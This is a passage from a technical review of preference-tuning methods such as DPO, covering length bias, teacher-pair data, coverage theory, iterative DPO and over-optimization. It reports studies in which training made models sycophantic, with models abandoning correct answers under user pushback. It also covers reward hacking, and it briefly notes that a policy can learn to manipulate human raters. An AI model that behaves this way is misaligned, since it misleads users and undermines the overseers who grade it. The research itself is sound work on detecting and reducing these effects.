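As before, ρ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the extra term adds 1 to the margin before training begins, so the pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs where the chosen answer may have been preferred for its length, and more from pairs where it was preferred despite being shorter.

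The penalty brought answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned starting model. Win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. A high β also kept answers short, but at the same average length, models trained with a low β and the penalty had higher win rates than models trained with a high β alone, by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

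The penalty did not fully remove the length bias from the implicit reward. The implicit reward had little or no positive correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policies generated, even in models trained with the penalty. A test on held-out comparisons could easily miss the remaining bias.

Developers can penalize length because they know about the problem and can count tokens. A length penalty does not protect against other traits, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that it did not prevent over-optimization either. The paper also found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in a one-billion-parameter model than in larger ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead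 changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood, and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

### The same bias in classic RLHF

DPO did not introduce the tendency toward longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models and PPO policies from Llama-7B on three datasets, and answers grew longer on all three.

| Dataset | What determined the label | Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Correlation between reward and length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
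|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | Human judgement | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange questions | Upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD conversations | The prompt that produced each answer | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 0.67 | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the fine-tuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated annotators used as judges may be biased towards longer answers, but the results suggest that the learned reward added little beyond a simple length rule.

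Singhal and colleagues trace most of the problem to reward models that learn the length bias in the data. DPO fits its implicit reward to the same kind of data, so it learns the bias too. The experiments with DPO and PPO used different models and mostly different data, so their results can't be used to tell which method amplifies the bias more.

### Delta learning and the data behind open models

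In many preference datasets, language models called teachers write both answers in each pair, and a student model learns from them. Delta learning pairs a strong teacher with a weak one and always labels the strong teacher's answer as chosen, without asking a rater or judge. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a student can learn from the difference between the two answers even if it could already write a better answer than either.

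Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, a series of openly documented models based on Llama 3. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts, mostly from strong models, and used GPT-4o to score them. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

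Training on their data raised the average score of Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 that the original data produced. The stronger teacher model scored only 57.5. GPT-4o's judgements matched the labels in 80.5% of pairs, and doing without them saved about $10,000.

The developers of Olmo 3 used both approaches. According to Blank and colleagues, the dataset contained 125,000 delta learning pairs, with Qwen3-32B as the strong teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the delta learning pairs and the judged pairs improved different benchmarks. In both kinds, the chosen answer tended to be longer, by more than 500 tokens in about a fifth of pairs, so the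 developers controlled for length during DPO.

Curci and colleagues had much less success with delta learning. They regenerated the answers in a preference dataset built for Olmo 2, making several versions that each used a single pair of teachers. The original data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised a one-billion-parameter student's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. During training, the implicit reward ranked the single-pair data correctly much more often than the original data, which suggests that students were learning to tell the teachers apart.

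Formatting often distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as bold text and hash marks. It scored the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of teachers and 100% for another. They did not change the formatting and retrain, so this does not prove that formatting caused the poor results. When they drew answers from nine models without a judge, three of four students did better than with a single pair of teachers, but still much worse than with judged data.

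The two sets of experiments used different students, teachers and prompts, and it is unclear why their results conflict. A large difference between teachers can evidently be useful, but the student may also learn parts of that difference that are not useful.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues provide the clearest example of an unintended trait, sycophancy. They measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Every model in the study could answer all 1,000 correctly. After the model answered, the user challenged it with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

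Olmo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage and stayed at about that level through the reinforcement learning that followed. In the paper's results table, training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate to 21%, and training on the delta learning pairs alone raised it to 38%, although the text gives 35% in one place.

The strong teacher, Qwen3-32B, was more than 20 times as likely as the weak one to give in to a challenge. To test whether this difference mattered, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers within the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with each teacher's rate in brackets.

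| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| Olmo-2-32B (27.1%) | Olmo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

Reversing the labels of the original pair cut the student's rate to 0.6%. This was a poor fix, however, because accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many answers no longer contained a readable choice. The ratio also does not explain some results. With Qwen3-14B as the chosen teacher and Qwen3-4B as the rejected one, the student's rate nearly doubled even though the chosen teacher was slightly less sycophantic. The teachers in each pair also differ in size and ability, which may account for some of the effect.

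The rise in sycophancy depended on the kind of challenge. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the fine-tuned Olmo 3 model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to only 0.6% of ordinary challenges but 59.1% of those that named an answer, so its low rate on ordinary challenges may reflect a tendency to repeat itself more than confidence in its answers.

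Blank and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 with KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and two variants of anchored preference optimization (APO), another contrastive method. The rates ranged from 32% to 45%, so all six methods matched or exceeded DPO. KTO does not compare answers in pairs, and ORPO and SimPO do not use a reference model, so neither feature is needed to raise the rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half the rise under DPO.

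The results for one APO variant and IPO are less certain because, after the challenge, the model trained with the APO variant gave no readable choice 49% of the time and the model trained with IPO 27%. For IPO, the paper also cites a different method with the same initials, so the IPO result may not apply to the squared loss described earlier.

The training data contained almost nothing that looked like the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. The data therefore did not favour agreement the way biased raters do.

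Filtering out as many as 60,000 training pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's internal activations differed between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, then removed the pairs whose difference most resembled the change that DPO had caused on the sycophancy test. They also used a second method to pick the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to increase sycophancy, but these raised it by less than 3 points more than 25,000 random pairs did. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset, so few individual examples are worth removing.

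Contrastive training does not always make a model more sycophantic. At Tülu 3's DPO stage, sycophancy fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its dataset with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the prompts and the starting model the same, the rate rose to 27.0%. The labelling method and the models that wrote the answers therefore mattered more than the prompts or the use of DPO. Blank and colleagues could not check whether the models that wrote the original chosen and rejected answers were about equally sycophantic, because the dataset does not identify which model wrote each answer.

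### Would a separate reward model learn the same trait?

In theory, RLHF would also move a policy towards the strong teacher's traits, because a separate reward model trained on the same pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss has the same ideal score as DPO's implicit reward, log(*p_C*/*p_R*). But the theory does not cover how either method generalizes to situations missing from the data, such as a user disputing a correct answer. Razin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit rewards can generalize differently even when they learn from the same comparisons.

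Blank and colleagues did not train a separate reward model, but Singhal and colleagues did, and their RLCD results offer indirect evidence because no rater compared the answers. One prompt asked a model for a helpful answer, another asked for an unhelpful one, and each answer was labelled according to its prompt. The reward model still learned to favour longer answers, and PPO made the policy's answers 59% longer. Balancing the lengths in the data barely reduced the correlation between length and reward, from 0.67 to 0.62.

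A separate reward model can therefore learn a side effect of how the answers were produced and pass it on to the policy. This may not hold for sycophancy, because length is visible in every answer, while the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data was not. Training a reward model on Olmo 3's delta learning pairs would test this directly, by showing whether the model scores giving in to a challenge above standing by a correct answer.

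### Checking the teachers before training

The most direct check is to test the teachers for behaviours that developers do not want in the student, including behaviours that never appear in the training data. For a pool of teachers, Blank and colleagues average how often each one shows the behaviour, weighted by how many chosen answers it wrote, and do the same for the rejected answers. A much higher average for the chosen answers is a reason to consider other teachers, though the Qwen3-14B result shows that similar averages do not guarantee safety. The test should also vary how the user applies pressure, since Qwen3-0.6B's results were very different when the challenge named an answer.

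Developers should also compare the answers themselves. In Curci and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In the original judged dataset, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Two pairs of Olmo 2 teachers produced weak students despite having almost no length bias, so checking length alone is not enough.

Developers can detect other formatting differences by training a simple classifier to predict which answer was chosen from formatting alone. They should test it on prompts held out of training and run it separately for each subject. If the strong teacher uses more headings in mathematics but fewer in code, the two differences can cancel out in the overall figures even though the student learns both. A high score may indicate a fault but does not prove one, since some formatting may be part of a better answer.

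If these checks reveal a large gap, using more teachers and a judge can reduce it, but the judge can add its own biases. Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. The judged half of Olmo 3's data also increased sycophancy, though by much less than the delta learning half.

A small trial run can catch what these checks miss if it uses enough data. Olmo 3's sycophancy rate was 14.3%, barely above its starting level, after training on 10,000 delta learning pairs, and 27.3% after training on 50,000.

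## Fixed datasets or fresh samples

Two Qwen models wrote all the answers in Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, so the policy learned from comparisons of answers it had not written. If a policy trained this way starts making a mistake that appears in none of the comparisons, such as inventing a source, the loss does not penalize it. In classic RLHF, the policy writes answers during training, so the mistake would appear in them and the reward model could give it a low score.

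In most experiments, training on fresh samples produces better policies than training on a fixed dataset. It is not obvious that fresh samples should help much. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so its score for an unfamiliar mistake is an extrapolation. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either.

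### Coverage

One explanation is that DPO needs better coverage: its data must represent more of the answers that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise for a dataset whose answers come from the reference model. Global coverage holds with constant *C* if, for every possible policy π, every prompt *x* and every answer *y*,

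$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires the reference model to give every answer a probability of at least 1/*C*, because one possible policy always gives that answer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30, so *C* would have to be at least 10^30. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Its constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

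Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to *C*√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on answers like those in the dataset. The bound for classic RLHF has the same form, with the local constant in place of *C*. They also prove that without global coverage, DPO can fail completely even when ε is small.

Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose DPO makes the implicit reward only 0.01 too low for both. With β at 0.1, each then has e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Because the reference model never gives that answer, the KL divergence becomes infinite, and so does the penalty in the RLHF objective. The error does not change the DPO loss, which depends only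 on the difference between the first two answers' implicit rewards, and that difference is still correct.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. Given any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the answers in the dataset by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability among other answers in any way gives another policy that minimizes it. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO.

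Classic RLHF is safer because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own answers, including the third. The proof also requires a limit on the reward model's scores, since an infinite score for the third answer would outweigh any penalty. If every score lies between −*R* and *R*, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. Developers usually clip or normalize rewards, so the assumption is realistic, but the bound on the divergence can be loose. If scores lie between −3 and 3 and β is 0.1, the bound is 60.

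A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite. Song and colleagues added the missing penalty to DPO to find out how much it matters in practice. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), computes the usual loss on the dataset and a KL penalty on fresh answers from the policy. The fresh answers need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, it cut the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 1.4-billion-parameter model also stayed closer to the reference model, but its four-point gain in win rate is less certain because results varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

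HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the missing penalty explains only part of the gap. The definition of global coverage is stricter than necessary for a real network, because it treats every answer as unrelated to the others. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, DPO was trained on comparisons among 50 of the answers and learned to favour the best of all 100, which was not in the training data. When the answers shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers without any information about their quality. A dataset may therefore be adequate without the best answers if it shows which of their features people prefer.

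### Five explanations tested

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause experimentally in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the answers. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on answers the policy had just written, labelled by a preference model trained on the same dataset.

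The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Instead of people, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model relabelled the original data and judged the results. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally produced better answers, and its best results beat those of offline training on all four tasks. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so tuning does not explain the gap. They then tested five possible explanations.

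| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the starting model, but no better than the original data |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of generated answers | The preference model ranked best, but a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its answers |
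| The contrastive loss is at fault | Fine-tune on the better answer of each pair, online and offline | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

Most surprisingly, the online policies wrote better answers but were worse at ranking the dataset's pairs. They stayed at or below 50% accuracy, while the offline policies reached 60–70%.

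The coverage theorems describe policies whose rewards fit the data accurately, whatever the order of training, so the shuffling test does not refute them. If the saved pairs stay in their original order, offline training repeats the online run. Shuffling keeps the same answers but makes the policy train on some of them long before it would have written them. A little shuffling did not affect performance, but more shuffling reduced it significantly. Coverage also explained more of the gap in larger models on two of three tasks, and under the non-contrastive loss, where training on the shuffled pairs matched online training.

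Tang and colleagues also varied how far the answers were from the starting model. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. The original data, whose answers had been used to fine-tune the starting model, also worked well. Kim and colleagues recommend adding high-quality answers to the data, based partly on a simplified model of DPO training. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that such answers help much less if the starting model would rarely write them.

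The golden model's preferences may be simpler than people's, and the policies are small by current standards. The tests also show only that none of the explanations is the whole cause, so several could still contribute.

### Online and iterative DPO

Developers can give DPO fresh samples by repeating a short procedure:

1. Train a reward model on the human comparisons, or choose another judge, such as a language model or human raters.
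2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt.
3. Have the judge rank the answers, and make the best one "chosen" and the worst one "rejected".
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and, usually, new prompts.

Online DPO draws fresh samples for every small batch, whereas iterative DPO draws them in a few large rounds. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 answers per prompt. Developers must also decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy each round. Kim and colleagues replace it.

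The procedure avoids PPO's value function and keeps a supervised loss, but it brings back other parts of classic RLHF, including the time spent generating answers from the policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports that three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.92 hours for ordinary DPO.

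A separate judge also makes reward hacking possible again. If a reward model overrates long answers, the highest-scoring of 25 samples will often be a long one. DPO then makes long answers more probable, and the next round's samples are even longer. Human raters can replace the reward model, but they cost more, and a policy can learn to manipulate them, as the KTO experiment with simulated users showed.

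Zhang and colleagues measured how errors in the judge affect the result. They trained policies on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, using a reward model based on Mistral-7B to supply the true preferences and reversing some of the training labels at random. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against a baseline model and one against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
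|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With accurate labels, iterative DPO needed three rounds to overtake ordinary DPO. It still did better with 30% of the labels reversed. With 45% reversed, the labels contained little information and produced a poor judge. Ordinary DPO still improved slightly on the starting model's true reward, while iterative DPO ended well below it. Repeated training with a poor judge can therefore produce a worse policy than training directly on the noisy labels.

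### How the sampling scheme shapes the policy

Even a perfect judge does not make the choice of samples neutral. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this using IPO, whose best policy has a simple formula. Let μ be the distribution from which developers draw the answers to compare, and let *w_μ(y)* be the chance that *y* beats an answer drawn from μ. Then

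$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{w_{\mu}(y)/\tau}$$

where τ is IPO's equivalent of β. Changing μ changes the average win rates and can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. With the reference model giving all three equal probability, A, which beats both rivals, comes out ahead only if C makes up less than 10% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always favours an answer that beats every rival, although a suitable one exists for each set of preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, DPO's ideal policy does not depend on μ in this way.

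Sampling better answers more often can sharpen the distinction between them, but it can also reduce variety. Suppose a good answer, a fairly good one and a useless one have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5. Both of the better answers beat the useless one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it hardly distinguish the two. If 90% of samples are useless and the rest are split equally between the better answers, IPO with τ at 0.1 multiplies the odds of the good answer over the fairly good one by 1.3. If the useless answer never appears, the factor is 10.

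These effects can accumulate when the policy supplies its own samples. If the good and the fairly good answer are the only options and start with equal probabilities, one round of IPO with τ at 1 multiplies the good answer's odds by 1.26, which raises its probability to 56%. With a fixed reference model, it stays at 56% however many rounds follow. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference model, the odds are multiplied by 1.26 every time, and the good answer's probability reaches 99% after 20 rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that, when preferences follow a consistent order with no ties, updating the reference model in this way eventually puts all the probability on one answer.

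Preference cycles cause a different problem. Suppose three answers each beat the next with probability ½ + *a*, a share λ of samples comes from the current policy, and α measures how closely the reference model follows that policy, from 0 for a fixed model to 1 for full replacement. The equal mix of the three answers is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

With 75% preferences, τ at 0.1, a fixed reference model and only fresh samples, the left side is 2.08, so the policy keeps moving around the cycle. If half the samples come from a fixed distribution instead, the left side falls to 0.52, and a policy that starts near the equal mix returns to it.

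Chen and colleagues find similar instability and collapse in DPO. They tested their predictions by applying the formulas to preferences among four answers, which they derived from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, but they did not train language models. Developers also usually stop after a few rounds, long before reaching the limits in the theorems. The results are still a reason to keep some fixed data and a fixed reference model, and to track the variety of answers from round to round.

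### Fresh samples or a separate preference model

Iterative DPO adds both fresh samples and a separate preference model, so either could explain its advantage. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by training a preference model on the original comparisons and using it to improve ordinary DPO. Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), keeps the fixed pairs but adds the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to choose each answer, so a pair might count as a 70% preference instead of a certain one.

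DP3O had an average win rate of 68.0%, compared with 63.3% for DPO and 72.7% for iterative DPO. The separate preference model thus closed about half the gap without fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but the remaining gap of nearly five points suggests that fresh samples also helped.

The preference model estimated the true probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even though both started from the same fine-tuned model. It was also better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 generated answers. DP3O performed worse when an implicit reward supplied the estimates, so softer labels alone do not explain the gain.

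The implicit reward's extra flexibility may be responsible, because scoring token by token may let it fit chance patterns in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, the implicit reward could memorize them, but the separate reward model could not. In these tests, though, the true preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, which suits the separate reward model well.

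### When judging is easier than generating

More broadly, Swamy and colleagues argue that a separate reward model can help because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A model might learn the checking rule from a few examples but need many more to learn every turn.

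According to this argument, the first stage of classic RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, so the second stage only needs to search policies that are best for simple rewards. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to no simple reward. Its implicit reward is also made up of next-token probabilities, each of which must reflect how good the possible continuations are. A separate reward model scores the finished answer, so it doesn't have to account for possible continuations.

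This argument is consistent with the equivalence between classic RLHF and DPO because it concerns which rewards training tends to find first, not which rewards each method can represent. DPO would reach the same result if its search were limited to policies that are best for simple rewards, but Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to impose this limit without training a reward model.

They tested the argument on Reddit summaries, using the same DPO loss, settings and starting model for offline and online training. Online DPO's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher across datasets of different sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed its result, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make the search easier. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries almost as well as one the same size as the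 policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

The argument predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

- **Two-word summaries.** A policy has little to plan when it writes only two words. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge must effectively know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although further offline training brought a little, so the policy had not reached its limit.

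Both results fit the prediction and so support the argument, but neither rules out other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the second task, the reward model could not see the reference summary and may have been a poor judge.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also finds that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model. But in Razin and colleagues' graph experiment, a DPO policy learned to judge routes without learning to produce them, so difficulty in generating good answers does not by itself make the implicit reward inaccurate.

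Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow in tasks that require long plans, such as extended conversations or tool use, but they did not test this. Their theory also predicts that this advantage will disappear with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

How close the answers are to the starting model matters more than whether training is strictly online. In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the starting model wrote all the answers and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point, though a further round of online DPO, starting from the offline policy, still improved the results. Sampling once from the starting model, labelling those answers and running ordinary DPO can therefore provide much of the benefit of a first round of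 online DPO.

A fixed dataset is also a reasonable choice when answers are short, the needed change is small, or the available judge is unreliable. It is riskier when other models wrote the data or when training must take the policy far from its starting point. If labels are too expensive, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, can limit how far the policy drifts and doesn't require a judge.

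| Check | Sign of poor coverage |
|---|---|
| Probability of the dataset's answers under the starting model | Much lower per token than for the model's own answers |
| KL divergence measured on the trained policy's own answers | A large rise while the loss on the dataset still looks good |
| Ranking accuracy and the quality of new answers | Accuracy rises but quality does not |
| A small trial round with fresh answers and a trusted judge | A clear improvement over the offline policy |

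The second check takes little compute, as Tang and colleagues estimated the KL divergence using one answer to each of 256 prompts. Training for too long can also raise the divergence, so developers should compare it with the quality of the answers. Testing whether a policy can rank its own answers is less useful, because even the online policies did no better than chance in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

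## How far to train before quality falls

Even with good labels and well-chosen answers, a developer has to decide when to stop training. A policy can continue to fit the preference signal better after its answers have started to get worse. This effect is called over-optimization, and researchers had measured it in classic RLHF before DPO existed.

### The curve in classic RLHF

Measuring over-optimization with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this by using a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model defined what counted as good, they could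 use it to score every policy.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score under PPO followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the runs. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL setting.) Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. The gold score then peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is about 20, and is back at its starting level when the divergence reaches about 148. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

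Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so policies trained against them peaked at a greater divergence and a higher score. In the example, lowering *b* to 0.35 moves the peak to a divergence of about 41 and a score of 2.24. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 it was barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

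Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer track quality. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimizing it would raise the gold score less than expected but never lower it.

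They also warn against comparing KL divergences between methods. Choosing the best of 60,000 sampled answers gives a divergence of only about 10, while PPO needs a far larger one to reach a similar gold score. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

### The same curve in direct methods

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this curve in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare summaries from both intermediate checkpoints and the final models with the dataset's own summaries on 256 held-out posts.

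With all three losses, policies with a moderate KL divergence had the highest win rates, and those that diverged further did worse. When β was small, most runs did best within the first 25% of the data and then declined as the divergence grew. With batches of 128 pairs, 25% of the data is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. A developer who trained for one full pass, as is common, would have trained well past the best model.

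The formula from classic RLHF fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but weak evidence that both kinds of training follow the same formula.

Quality declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. At the same β, IPO models also stayed closer to the reference model, so part of IPO's advantage may be that its runs ended before the models had moved far enough for quality to fall. The same β constrains models to different degrees under different losses, as the earlier comparison of loss curves showed.

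The smallest models did worst. They moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects where quality peaks. The two results seem to conflict but may agree, because in a direct method the policy also contains the reward. A larger policy therefore has a larger reward model inside it, and in classic RLHF a larger reward model delayed the peak. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

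The hump also appears with models other than Pythia and when GPT-4 is not the judge. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarization test with Llama-3.2-3B and replaced GPT-4 with a gold reward model. With weak regularization, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data. These are all small models, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the effect keeps shrinking at larger sizes.

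### Reward hacking without a reward model

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that moves probability towards answers with a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. It includes DPO among the methods that can cause this.

Applying the definition to DPO is awkward, because the only candidate for the proxy is the implicit reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the implicit reward is

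$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In direct preference optimization, the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own answers equals the KL divergence from the reference model multiplied by β. It rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, whether the answers get better or worse. A developer therefore has no independent proxy score to compare with true quality. Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking ill-defined for these methods. They use the term "over-optimization" instead, meaning that past some point, moving further from the reference model makes answers worse.

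Over-optimization also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen many times, because quality starts to fall before training has used any preference pair twice. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to poor data coverage in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

A policy trained offline never samples the answers missing from its data, so it is less obvious how errors about them can affect it. They can do so partly because the DPO loss has many equally good solutions. Rafailov and colleagues offer a further explanation based on how a language model builds an answer token by token. They treat the model as if it assigned each partial answer a value that combines the values of every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. This combination is close to an average under the reference model when β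 is large, but close to the maximum when β is small, so a single overrated token can dominate it.
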